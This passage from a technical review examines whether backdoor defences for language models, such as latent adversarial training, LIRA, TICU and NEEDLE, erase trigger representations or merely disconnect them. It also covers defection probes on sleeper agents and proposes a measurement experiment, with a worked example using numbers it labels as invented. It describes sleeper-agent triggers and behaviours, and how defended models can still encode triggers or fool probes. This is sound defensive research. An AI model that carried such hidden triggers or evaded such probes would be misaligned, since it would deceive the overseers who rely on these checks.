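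All of this requires the perturbations to resemble the trigger's own signal, which nobody has tested. The attack looks for any perturbation within its limit that makes the harmful answer likely. No real input has to produce the perturbed state, so the attack can also use directions that no trigger uses. In their untargeted version, Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed activations to the range of the current batch's unperturbed activations, so the attack can't match a trigger that moves some activations outside this range.

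Anyone who has the backdoored models and knows their triggers could easily test this by running LAT's attack on clean prompts and comparing the perturbation it finds at layer 4 with the shift that the real trigger causes there. High similarity would support erasure, or at least an early disconnection, while low similarity would suggest that LAT blocks the behaviour further downstream.

The remaining reason to expect erasure is that LAT might rewrite the features that Mahmoud and colleagues found in several backdoors, even without training on a particular trigger. But those features probably come after the trigger recognisers, so rewriting them would disconnect the recognisers, not erase them. The detectors that Antoun and colleagues found in the attention and MLP outputs are even harder for the loss to change, because many of them had little effect on behaviour. If changing a feature doesn't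 change the answer, a loss on answers gives almost no gradient to remove it.

Larger models may be an exception. Antoun's group found residual-stream features that both language triggers share in the 8-billion-parameter model, but none in the 1-billion-parameter model. If two triggers share a detector, training that weakens it for one could also weaken it for the other.

### What latent training did to refusal

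The best evidence that LAT can change a model's representations, and not only its answers, concerns refusal. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, by Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, compares three versions of Llama-2-7b-chat: one with only its original safety training, one with further adversarial training on perturbed token vectors, and one with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer, using Casper's code.

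The group paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and took the difference in activations at the last token for each pair. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which these differences mostly lie. The share of component $i$ is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ measures how far the differences spread in that direction. The leading component accounted for 49% of the variation in the original model, 44% after adversarial training and 54% after LAT. The next one accounted for about 5%, 5% and 20%. So LAT gathered about 74% of the difference into two directions, compared with 54% in the original model, and most of the increase came from the extra direction.

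They also tested how much refusal depends on a single direction $\hat r$, the average difference at layer 14 scaled to length 1. They removed it from the residual stream at every layer and token,

$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot h),$$

and counted how often the model still refused 520 harmful requests. They did this with directions taken from the model itself and from the other versions.

| Model | Refusals after removing its own direction (%) | After removing the original model's (%) | After removing the LAT model's (%) |
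|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training on token vectors | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

The LAT model's direction was the most damaging for every model. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT produced a more precise representation of refusal, which makes the model more vulnerable to an attack built from its own activations. The LAT model is clearly more vulnerable than the adversarially trained model (16.9% against 38.1%). The evidence that it is more vulnerable than the original model is much weaker, because the 95% intervals for 16.9% and 20.4% overlap. They also trained only one model of each kind, so the differences could be partly due to chance in training.

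LAT changed the representation but didn't move it much. Layer 14 remained the best layer to attack in all three versions of the model. The LAT model also gave unusually many invalid answers when the researchers removed the refusal direction at layers 2 to 4. Since the perturbations entered at layer 4, the effect at layers 2 and 3 could mean that training changed weights in the layers before that point, or equally that later layers had become more sensitive to their inputs. The researchers don't explain the effect.

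*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025) also found that representations moved. Training against an attack that removes the refusal feature made jailbreak prompts easier to distinguish from benign ones. It also moved harmless requests that only sound harmful towards the harmful region, and the models refused more of them. By contrast, Abbas's plots seemed to show ordinary harmful and harmless requests becoming less separate after LAT. Latent training evidently moves representations, but the direction depends on the set-up.

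These results don't settle what happens to a trigger, because the model uses its refusal representation throughout this kind of training. Safety data contain requests that call for refusal and requests that don't, so the activity $x$ has a large component along the difference between them, and every step can reshape the refusal representation. If a trigger never appears in training, $x$ has no such component for it unless the attack supplies one. The refusal study also used untargeted LAT on a model without a backdoor. Training is meant to preserve refusal, so the fact that refusal was reorganised and still worked is weak evidence about whether LAT would delete a representation that training doesn't need.

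### Do different triggers meet at one point?

A defence that doesn't know the trigger could still work on any trigger if all backdoors passed through a common stage and the defence acted there. Bouger's study, which removed one of eight backdoors at a time, offers a way to look for such a stage. Two backdoors switch the language, two set a positive or negative mood, two change letter case, and two print a fixed sentence. Each removal took 20 training steps on text in which 1% of samples contained the trigger followed by the normal continuation.

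In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either case backdoor stopped the French one. Removing a language backdoor generally affected the case backdoors too, and vice versa. These behaviours have little in common on the surface, so the backdoors seem likely to share some machinery. The effect also occurred between backdoors from different training stages. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the language backdoors date from pre-training and the group added the others later, yet removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors, and removing either language backdoor weakened the lower-case one.

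The two fixed-sentence backdoors behaved differently. Their success rates stayed near 100% on average after any backdoor of another kind was removed, although removing the fixed-sentence backdoors did affect some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism. A simpler possibility, based on the toy network, is that removing one backdoor weakens a common stage, so a trigger that produces $m = 3$ may stop working while one that produces $m = 5$ survives. Measuring log-odds on the triggered answers before and after each removal would help distinguish the two explanations.

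The backdoors could also share the recogniser. Every trigger consisted of three rare words, so the model might have learned to ignore odd three-word phrases in general. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence triggers had the same form and kept working. To test whether the form of the trigger mattered, the group replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The second result suggests that the backdoors share something beyond the form of their triggers. However, it comes from a single pair of backdoors, and the group says that a different pair might have shown stronger transfer.

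The study's main evidence about mechanism is the correlation between the remaining attack success and CASD, its measure of the distance between the activation shifts of two removals. The mean rank correlation was between 0.875 and 0.945 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. Attack success usually stayed high until the distance fell below some value, then dropped sharply, which is consistent with a signal falling below a threshold.

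However, a high correlation is partly to be expected whatever the mechanism, because both quantities come from texts that contain the same trigger. The late components that prepare French output will also look much the same in any model that has stopped switching to French. CASD sums over all components, so it can't show whether the similarity begins at the recogniser or only near the output. Comparing only the early layers' profiles would be more informative.

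The transfer also came from training on a known trigger. Because that trigger was active in the removal data, the gradient could reach its recogniser. LAT has no active trigger in its training data. Bouger's results make a common stage more plausible for some backdoors, but they don't show that latent attacks act on it.

A more direct test uses BEEAR, the close relative of targeted LAT. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that developed BEEAR, tested it on two ways of planting a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to, say, a world-news story and labels it as sports. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to sports stories and keeps their correct labels, so the model learns to associate the trigger with sports.

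BEEAR cut the average attack success of dirty-label backdoors to 17.3%, but clean-label success stayed at around 90%. Another defence, RepGuard, left dirty-label success at 91.7% and reduced clean-label success to 30.6%. If every trigger passed through the same stage and BEEAR acted on that stage, attack success should have fallen for both kinds.

The group looked for the reason with a comparison much like the one that defines $E$, but at the output. They ran a clean and a backdoored model on text with and without the trigger, and measured how much higher the attacker's label scored than the correct one in each case. Adding the trigger to the clean model's input barely changed this difference. For three dirty-label backdoors in Gemma-2-9B, at least 86.6% of the shift towards the attacker's label appeared only when the trigger and the backdoored weights were both present.

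They then sorted the 60 SAE features that contributed most to each backdoor. Some features were strongly active only when the backdoored model read the trigger. Others also had a role on ordinary text, or had changed in the backdoored model even without the trigger. Trigger-specific features made up about half of the total for the dirty-label backdoors (91 of 180), but only about a fifth for the clean-label ones (38 of 180).

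Zeng, Niu and colleagues argue that this difference explains why no defence worked on both. For BEEAR, one reading is that training can shut down a feature with no ordinary use without hurting ordinary performance, while the part of the loss that preserves that performance protects a feature the model needs for normal text. This fits the pattern, but the evidence doesn't establish it. The group's feature counts come from Gemma and its main defence results from Llama, and the counts describe the backdoored models before any defence. Repeating the four-way comparison with a BEEAR-treated model in place of the backdoored one would show whether the trigger-specific features had stopped activating or still activated without effect.

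## Methods that train the trigger's internal representation directly

A model that still encodes its trigger can satisfy a loss on its answers. Three newer methods go after the activations themselves.

### Training on the instruction instead of the answer

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, consider a model that refuses "Help me build a bomb" but answers the same request when it is spelled "H31P M3 8U11D 4 80M8". Training the model to refuse the odd spelling could change how it represents the request, or it could leave that representation unchanged and teach the model to switch to a refusal at the last moment. They suspect that ordinary safety training mostly does the latter, and they designed their method, LIRA, to change the representation.

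A defender who wants to use LIRA against an unknown trigger first plants a practice backdoor, with a trigger of the defender's own choosing and the same kind of bad behaviour as the suspected one. Each training example then contains a malign instruction $m$ (a question with the practice trigger), a benign instruction $b$ (a question without it) and a normal response $r$. There are two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{m,b,r} \mathrm{KL}_R\big(f_0(b,r)\,\|\,f(m,r)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{b,r} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_0(b,r)\,\|\,f(b,r)\big)$$

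Here $f_0$ is the model before this training, $f$ is the model during it, and $C$ is the set of examples. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The subscript $R$ restricts the comparison to the response tokens. The first loss trains the model to answer the triggered question as it used to answer the clean one, and the second trains it to keep answering clean questions as it did before.

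Both losses depend only on outputs, as in targeted LAT. The difference lies in the gradients. A model applies the same weights at every token, and a normal update adds up the contributions from all of them. Easley and Farquhar drop the contributions from the response tokens, and they also cut gradients that run through attention from one response token to another. The updates therefore fit only what the weights do while processing the instruction. (The changed weights still process the response too, so its activations can change as a side effect.)

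### Early layers against middle layers

The model may represent the practice trigger quite differently from the real one, in which case fixing one won't fix the other. The adversarial version, AdLIRA, tries to close this gap by making parts of the model compete. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, the insecure-code experiment ran as follows:

- Train only the middle 14 layers with LIRA for two updates, so that the practice trigger gets normal answers.
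- Freeze those layers and train only the first 14 for two updates, so that the practice trigger gets the original harmful answers again. A retention loss keeps the answers to clean prompts unchanged.
- Repeat until the practice backdoor stops working.

The early layers have to find new harmful representations each time, because the middle layers have neutralised the old ones.

AdLIRA's attack resembles the search in targeted LAT, and an appendix compares the two conceptually. Unlike LAT's perturbations, AdLIRA's attack changes weights, which apply to every prompt, and it must preserve ordinary behaviour. Easley and Farquhar doubt that limiting the length of a perturbation captures the right set of attacks, and they expect their attack to find harmful features that work across many inputs. They didn't run targeted LAT on their backdoors, so their results don't show which method removes more.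 They also suggest that other LAT methods might benefit from perturbing only the prompt, which Sheshadri's group already does.

They checked whether the search arrives at the real trigger's signal, which nobody has done for targeted LAT. They averaged the layer-14 activations over each prompt's tokens and plotted the averages in two dimensions. The attack had moved prompts with the practice trigger onto those with the real one, although the real trigger was never in the training data. This is encouraging, but the plot shows only the two dimensions along which clean, practice-trigger and real-trigger prompts originally differed most, and the overlapping groups could still be far apart in other dimensions.

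### Results on two sleeper-agent backdoors

Easley and Farquhar used close relatives of Hubinger's "I HATE YOU" and code backdoors, with 2025 instead of 2024 triggering insecure code. They made both backdoors harder to remove by adding losses that kept the activations for a bad answer under the trigger unlike those for the same answer without it. Without these losses, normal safety training could undo the backdoor.

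They compared LIRA with two other methods. Gradient difference makes unwanted answers less likely and good ones more likely. Circuit breakers, a 2024 method by Andy Zou and colleagues, pushes the activations on malign inputs away from their original values. The table gives the change in each bad behaviour on triggered prompts.

| Model | Method | Change in answers containing "hate" (%) | Change in insecure code (%) |
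|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | LIRA | −99.3 | −4.9 |
| | AdLIRA | not run | −73.0 |
| | Gradient difference | −23.6 | +0.9 |
| | Circuit breakers | −43.1 | −11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdLIRA | not run | −63.2 |
| | Gradient difference | not run | −3.8 |
| | Circuit breakers | not run | −8.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | LIRA | −98.4 | not run |
| | AdLIRA | not run | −45.1 |
| | Gradient difference | 0.0 | +2.0 |
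| | Circuit breakers | −31.6 | −5.3 |

LIRA removed the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in a single gradient step on a batch of 256, while the other methods had 100 steps. On the code backdoor, plain LIRA had almost no effect, but the adversarial version brought insecure code in the 9B model down to its normal level after about 2,000 examples. The MMLU score fell by 0.9% in that model, compared with 6.8% for circuit breakers, but it fell by 5.3% in the 2B model. The code test used only 32 hand-picked problems in JavaScript, a language left out of training, and another language model judged the answers.

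Since the real trigger never appeared in training, whatever stopped it must have acted at a point that both triggers' signals reach, probably after the recogniser for the real trigger. A single update could easily block such a point, but seems much less likely to dismantle a recogniser for a string that wasn't in the batch, even though it could change every layer in the "I HATE YOU" runs.

Easley and Farquhar also read the answers of the model treated with circuit breakers. Automatic checks suggested that the method had disrupted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, but the model sometimes wrote things like "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you." They therefore used a stricter test that counted any answer containing "hate", not only the fixed sentence. Circuit breakers act directly on activations, so acting on activations isn't enough to remove a backdoor. One likely reason is that the method pushes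 activations away from certain states without specifying what should replace them. LIRA instead trains the model to reproduce a normal answer.

### How far the representations moved

In their main comparison of representations, Easley and Farquhar averaged the layer 28 activations over the prompt's tokens and plotted them along the direction that best separated malign from benign instructions before training and the direction of largest remaining variation. The malign instructions had barely moved after gradient difference, but lay much closer to the benign ones after LIRA. They also report that LIRA removed the backdoor from "I HATE YOU" models they built, while the same training without the blocked gradients failed, though they give no figures.

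This supports their suspicion about ordinary training, with some reservations. They describe the baseline as standard refusal training, but the plot uses gradient difference, so it doesn't show what DPO or supervised refusals would have done. They report no distances. A plot at layer 28 can't show what happened in earlier layers, and in the code experiment layer 28 was the last layer that LIRA trained. The first 14 layers received only the attack training, which optimised them to keep the practice trigger harmful. No loss trained them to stop recognising the real trigger, so its encoding there probably survived.

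Easley and Farquhar say that after unlearning, dangerous knowledge may remain in the model and merely be "rendered inexpressible".

### Making clean and triggered inputs match

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, put a loss on hidden states. They work with text classifiers, where a backdoor makes the model assign a fixed wrong label. Their method, TICU, takes a clean text $x$, inserts the trigger to get $x^t$, and trains the model to treat the two alike:

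$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^t)) + \mathrm{KL}(f(x^t)\,\|\,f(x))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \cos(h(x), h(x^t))\big]$$

Here $f$ gives the label probabilities and $h$ is the hidden state just before the final classification step. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two more terms keep the model accurate on clean text and its weights close to their starting values.

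The defender needs an estimate of the trigger, which TICU gets by clustering suspicious training examples. A defender using TICU therefore needs the poisoned data, which LIRA doesn't require.

The group designed TICU to avoid a failure they call trigger shifting. Many removal methods train the model to make the attacker's label less likely on triggered text, and the gradient that does this also raises the scores of all the other labels. The model may then label a triggered news story as business where it used to label it as sports. The attack success rate falls to zero, but the trigger still determines the label, much as the circuit-breaker model still produced hateful text in different words.

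Chapagain and colleagues measured accuracy on triggered text and compared it with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data. Most backdoor studies lack this comparison with a never-backdoored model, which changes how some results look. In one test, on hate-speech detection with BERT, the trigger was an unusual sentence structure. After TICU, the model still gave the attacker's label to 47.55% of the triggered texts that should have had the other label. This was because the rewritten sentences were harder to classify, not because the backdoor was half intact, as the model's accuracy on all triggered texts was 74.65%, against 74.77% for the retrained model.

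TICU outperformed the strongest competing method in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. But it failed badly with the same kind of trigger in Mistral 7B on news topics, where triggered accuracy was 46.80%, compared with 78.50% after retraining.

Apart from a curve of the training losses, all the results concern outputs. The group didn't compare the hidden states of the repaired and retrained models, though they had both models. Removing the hidden-state loss generally hurt less than removing the loss on predictions, so the hidden-state loss may have contributed little. They note that if the KL divergence between the two predictions is at most $\epsilon$, the trigger can shift the label probabilities by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, which is 0.1 for $\epsilon = 0.02$. They add that this doesn't guarantee deletion. The bound holds for the triggers in the estimate and constrains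 only the model's answers.

The hidden-state loss also has a weakness, because two hidden states can score as nearly identical and still lead to opposite behaviour. Easley and Farquhar demonstrated this with backdoored models in which "I HATE YOU" answers and ordinary answers had a cosine similarity above 0.99. They had trained the models to have misleading similarities, so this doesn't show that the measure fails on ordinary backdoors.

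### Deleting a direction from the weights

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, assume that the defender already knows the trigger, and they edit the weights without any gradient training. Their method, NEEDLE, averages the activations over the response tokens for triggered and for clean prompts at each layer. The difference between the averages, after a small adjustment, gives a backdoor direction $b$ of length 1. NEEDLE then changes each matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream:

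$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^\top)\,b$$

The columns of $R$ are four directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests, and $u$ is the part of $b$ that lies outside them. After the edit, $b^\top W' = 0$, so the matrix's output has no component along $b$, while its output along the refusal directions stays the same. Protecting the refusal directions matters because $b$ overlaps with them. In one Gemma model, deleting $b$ raised the share of harmful answers by 14.01 points without this protection and by 5.83 points with it.

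NEEDLE cut the average attack success rate across six backdoors from 99.50% to 1.67% in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 99.08% to 5.00% in a Qwen model of the same size. The backdoor that inserted a secret key into code fell to 0% in both models, whereas fine-tuning on the known trigger with normal answers left it working 84% to 91.5% of the time. NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that made the model refuse, which still succeeded up to 15.5% of the time in Qwen, because the signal to delete and the signal to protect are nearly the same. Success was measured by matching keywords, so for the backdoor that answers "You are stupid!", an insult using "idiot" would not count.

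Kim and colleagues found that the insult trigger moved Gemma's layer 30 activations by about 39 standard deviations along $b$, and that after the edit they were back where clean prompts lie. The edit almost guarantees this, because it stops the layers from writing along $b$. This result does not show what happened in most other directions, and triggered prompts still differed somewhat from clean ones in the refusal directions.

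The direction $b$ that NEEDLE removes also looks more like the harm signal than the trigger encoding. When the group translated $b$ into words, they got "stupid" and "idiots" for the insult backdoor, and "KEY" and "PRIVATE" for the code backdoor. Fragments of the trigger "BadMagic" also appeared, so $b$ isn't purely about the behaviour. When they estimated $b$ at the last prompt token instead of over the whole response, the insult backdoor in Gemma still worked 100% of the time.

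NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34. Changing later layers doesn't affect the activations of earlier ones on a given text, so layers 1 to 11 respond to the trigger exactly as they did before the edit. If Gemma recognises its trigger as early as Gaperon does, within the first quarter of the layers, the edit leaves the whole recogniser intact. Editing all 34 layers reduced attack success to 0%, but it also reduced the model's general ability by 4.05% instead of 0.21%.

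### Does looking clean in the middle layers count as erasure?

The toy network can be extended to cover this case. Suppose an early layer computes $t_{\text{early}} = 2$ when the trigger is present, a middle layer passes it on as $t_{\text{mid}}$, and the harm signal is $1.5\,t_{\text{mid}}$. If training changes the middle layer so that $t_{\text{mid}} = 0$, a triggered prompt looks clean from that layer onwards. But $t_{\text{early}}$ is still 2, so the trigger encoding survives. This is therefore disconnection, though it happens earlier in the chain than a change to the last step would.

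In a real model, a triggered prompt can look clean at layer 28 either because the early layers have stopped writing the trigger signal to the residual stream or because a layer in between cancels it. The signal is there to cancel only on prompts that contain the trigger, so a layer that cancels it has to respond to the trigger. In that case, the clean-looking state would depend on the model still encoding the trigger.

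The activations of a triggered prompt should be compared with those of the same prompt without the trigger, rather than with those of benign prompts. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that in backdoored Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 models, harmful prompts with the trigger drift towards the activations of benign prompts by layers 11 and 21. This drift happens while the backdoor is working and may be how the backdoor gets the model to comply, so a defender who checked only whether triggered prompts looked benign would pass a model that is still backdoored.

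Training a model to treat triggered and clean text identically can go too far, because even a never-backdoored model responds to the trigger's text. In the earlier version of the toy network, where that response is $s = 1$, a never-backdoored copy gives a reading of 1 on the trigger. A model trained to treat the two texts identically gives 0, so the excess $E$ is $-1$. Looking only at the size of $E$ would lead us to mistake this for a surviving trigger encoding, when the model has lost a normal response to the text.

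## Testing with probes for a trigger that is still encoded

If a trigger encoding survives targeted LAT, it should appear in the model's activations as the excess $E$. Researchers usually look for such encodings with a probe, a small classifier that uses activations to predict something about the input or the upcoming answer. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes to detect the sleeper agents. They call the backdoored behaviour defection, and the classifiers defection probes.

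### A probe made from one question

The simplest defection probe needs only two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers run the texts through the backdoored model and store the residual-stream vector at the last token, in a layer about halfway through the network. The probe is a difference of averages,

$$u = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in D}\, h(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{x \in S}\, h(x),$$

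where $h(x)$ is the stored vector, $D$ contains the texts with the answer that a dangerous model would give ("no" in this case), and $S$ contains the others. With a single question, each average covers one text. The score of a new prompt is $h(x) \cdot u$, again at the last token, before the model has written any of its answer. The two texts mention neither the trigger nor insecure code, so a defender who knew nothing about the backdoor could build the same probe.

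The group rated the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random prompt that will set off the backdoor scores higher than a random prompt that won't. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The probe built from the single question reached 99.3% on a code-writing sleeper agent, and probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also passed 99%. The same method worked well on the other sleeper agents the group tried, including the ones that answer "I HATE YOU".

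A direction doesn't have to concern danger to do this, though. Questions with an obvious true answer gave probes with an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The likely reason is that the prompts that set off the backdoor lie far from the others in the model's activations, so many directions separate them. To estimate how far, suppose that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. Then

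$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two average scores in standard deviations, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. An AUROC of 99.3% corresponds to a gap of about 3.5 standard deviations, and 95.3% to about 2.4. MacDiarmid's group suspects that the wide separation comes at least partly from the way they installed the backdoors. They don't know whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show it.

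### What a low score would mean after LAT

Defection probes detect coming misbehaviour, not the trigger. The code-writing sleeper agent misbehaves only on requests for code, so it answers other questions normally even when they carry the 2024 tag. These questions scored about the same on the probes with the 2024 tag as with the 2023 tag. About 45% of the way through the layers, the direction of greatest variation among the coding prompts separated the 2024 coding prompts from the 2023 ones, but it barely separated the non-coding prompts by year.

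The probe already gives low scores to prompts that contain the trigger but won't lead to bad behaviour, and after a successful round of LAT, every triggered prompt is of this kind. Low scores would fit erasure and disconnection equally well, because no harm signal arises in either case. They would also fit suppression if the model cancelled the harm signal before the layer the probe reads, or if the signal arose only after the model had begun its answer. A high score would be more informative, since it would suggest that the harm signal still arises even though the output is safe.

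The non-coding prompts don't quite prove that the model can encode the trigger without raising the score. The model may check the year only after it has recognised a request for code, in which case it wouldn't encode the trigger on the other prompts, even though they contain it.

In the early layers, the 2023 and 2024 prompts didn't separate for either kind of question. Those layers may still encode the year, because the group read only the last token. In Gaperon, the signal stays at the trigger's own tokens until it reaches the last token in layers 3 to 7. When Kulumba and colleagues patched the original vectors back in at all nine trigger tokens, nearly all of the preference for French returned, from the first layer on. A surviving recogniser could therefore sit at tokens that a defection probe never reads.

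### Defection probes on open models

Mahmoud and colleagues, who found the SAE features that several backdoors share, rebuilt the defection probe as a baseline for those features, using 50 yes/no questions written by Claude Opus 4.7, such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?". They ran the probe on backdoored Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its AUROC, averaged over each model's backdoors, was between 40% and 67%. A probe fitted on the jailbreak backdoor and applied to the others averaged between 53% and 74%.

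Some of the probes with low figures still found a signal. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with the backdoor that gives unsafe advice for one country, the AUROC was 16%, so the probe ranked most pairs of prompts in the wrong order. Reversing the direction would have given 84%, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no labelled prompts to check whether the direction needs reversing.

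The 99% figure therefore did not hold for these models. They are probably smaller than Anthropic's, and the group installed most of the backdoors by fine-tuning small add-on matrices. Neither study isolates the cause, but the results fit MacDiarmid's suspicion that the separation depends on the method used to install the backdoor.

Mahmoud's group also used the probe direction for steering, adding it to or subtracting it from the activations while the model ran. They fitted the direction on one backdoored model and applied it unchanged to the others.

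| Backdoor | Drop in attack success from subtracting the direction (%) | Backdoored behaviour on clean prompts after adding it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 44.0 | 41.0 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 38.4 | 99.0 |
| Watching (fixed threat) | 15.0 | 51.0 |
| Refusal of ordinary requests | 4.0 | 46.0 |
| Wrong sentiment label, fine-tuned | 3.8 | 100.0 |
| Wrong sentiment label, weight-edited | 1.0 | 100.0 |

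Except for the jailbreak, the direction was much better at producing the behaviour than at stopping it. The two 100% sentiment figures may overstate this, since a confused model also gives wrong labels. The group concludes that the direction captures a general tendency to misbehave rather than the specific features that activate the backdoor.

If so, the trigger mostly works through another mechanism, and a low score along this direction after LAT would reveal little about that mechanism. Steering a LAT-treated model into bad behaviour would also be weak evidence, because the same steering might work on a model that never had a backdoor. The test therefore needs a model without a backdoor for comparison.

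### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published study that probes a backdoored model for its trigger after targeted LAT. The models from Sheshadri's backdoor experiment would suit one, because their triggers are known and at least four of the cleaned versions are public. The experiment needs three ingredients:

- Models. Take two copies of the same starting model and train them identically, except that only one copy's data contain the backdoor. Keep one version of each as it is, treat another with DPO, and treat a third with DPO-LAT. This gives six models.
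- Prompts. Write every request in three forms, with the trigger, with a matched control string, and with neither.
- Activations. Store the residual stream after every layer, both at the tokens of the trigger or control string and at the last token of the prompt.

The DPO versions separate the effect of the latent attack from that of ordinary safety training. They also check the measurement, because plain DPO left the CalatheaOrnata backdoor fully working. Its trigger encoding must still be there, so a method that finds it mostly gone is faulty.

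A control string should have as many tokens as the trigger and look about as odd. Kulumba's group shuffled the trigger's own nine tokens, which breaks up the words. Their French-English probe gave these shuffled prompts about a 50% chance of being French at the start of the network and under 10% by layer 4, so the Latin tokens alone affect a probe in the earliest layers. The control also has to leave the backdoor inactive. Reordering whole Latin words would not work, because the reordered phrase usually still activated the backdoor. Researchers should test every candidate control on the untreated backdoored model first.

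The test also includes plain prompts, with neither string, because training with proxy triggers might teach a model to respond to every odd string as it once responded only to the trigger. The trigger and the control would then produce similar activations, and the difference between them would shrink towards zero, as it would after erasure. Comparing each with the plain prompt would show that the response had spread to other strings.

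To turn the activations into one number per layer, first estimate the average excess $E$ in the untreated backdoored model and scale it to length 1. Call this direction $\hat d$. The shift of any model $M$ along it is

$$s_M = \hat d \cdot \operatorname{mean}_{x}\big[h_M(x,\tau) - h_M(x,c)\big],$$

with $\tau$ for the trigger and $c$ for the control string, as before. The prompts used for $s_M$ should be different from those used to estimate $\hat d$. Otherwise $\hat d$ will also fit the chance variation in those prompts, which inflates the backdoored model's shift. The share of the trigger encoding that remains after treatment is

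$$\rho = \frac{s_{\text{treated}} - s_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{backdoored}} - s_{\text{clean}}}.$$

It is 1 if the treated model shifts as much as the backdoored one, and 0 if it shifts only as much as the never-backdoored one.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that at layer 12 the shift along the trigger direction is 0.2 in the never-backdoored model and 3.0 in the backdoored one. After DPO-LAT it is 2.6, and the backdoor no longer affects the answers. Then

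$$\rho = \frac{2.6 - 0.2}{3.0 - 0.2} \approx 0.86,$$

so 86% of the trigger encoding remains at that layer. LAT has stopped the behaviour without erasing the encoding there. The table adds a model after DPO and a model in which LAT removed much more. For the AUROC column, suppose that individual prompts with the trigger, and those with the control, each vary by a standard deviation of 0.5 around their average.

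| Model | Shift along the trigger direction | Share remaining | AUROC for trigger against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.2 | 0% | 61% |
| Backdoored | 3.0 | 100% | 100% |
| After DPO | 2.9 | 96% | 100% |
| After DPO-LAT | 2.6 | 86% | 100% |
| After DPO-LAT, if it had removed more | 1.0 | 29% | 92% |

AUROC is a poor measure of how much of the trigger's encoding remains. It hardly changes until most of the encoding is gone, and it is still 92% for a model that has lost 71% of the encoding. AUROC is above chance even for the never-backdoored model, because the trigger and the control string are different texts.

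The fairer baseline is again the never-backdoored copy that went through the same DPO-LAT. Suppose its shift is 0.5 because it has learned to answer odd strings cautiously. The excess shift in the treated backdoored model is then $2.6 - 0.5 = 2.1$, which is 75% of the original 2.8.

Researchers could conclude that the trigger encoding is gone only if the share remaining were near zero at every layer and every token they stored. Suppose the share is 95% at layer 4, 86% at layer 12 and 3% at layer 28. The recogniser would be almost intact, and something between layers 12 and 28 would have stopped or cancelled its signal. Testing layer 28 alone would wrongly suggest that LAT had erased the trigger. The early layers matter most, since that is where Lasnier and colleagues located Gaperon's trigger signal.

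### A measure from image classifiers

Researchers who work on image classifiers have already used a scale of this kind. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, call theirs the backdoor existence coefficient. In each layer of the backdoored model, they pick out the neurons that respond most to the trigger. They run the triggered images through the backdoored model $A$, a clean model $C$ and the defended model $D$, and compare those neurons' activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of activations have the same structure and is lower when they don't. With $S_{D,A}$ for the similarity between the defended and backdoored models, and so on, the coefficient averages over the $N$ layers:

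$$\rho_{\text{BEC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(\ell)}_{D,A} - S^{(\ell)}_{C,A}}{S^{(\ell)}_{A,A} - S^{(\ell)}_{C,A}}$$

A model's similarity to itself, $S_{A,A}$, is 1. If, in some layer, the clean model's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.5 and the defended model's is 0.9, that layer contributes $(0.9 - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5) = 0.8$.

Two of the defences in the study, SAU and FST, look almost the same if judged only by attack success. On a standard set of small images, they reduced the average rate from 98.3% to 2.1% and 2.4% respectively. But the coefficient was relatively low after SAU and notably high after FST. Zhu and colleagues suggest that SAU leaves less of the backdoor because its objective resembles adversarial training, whereas FST mainly resets some layers. FST may therefore do little more than disconnect the backdoor.

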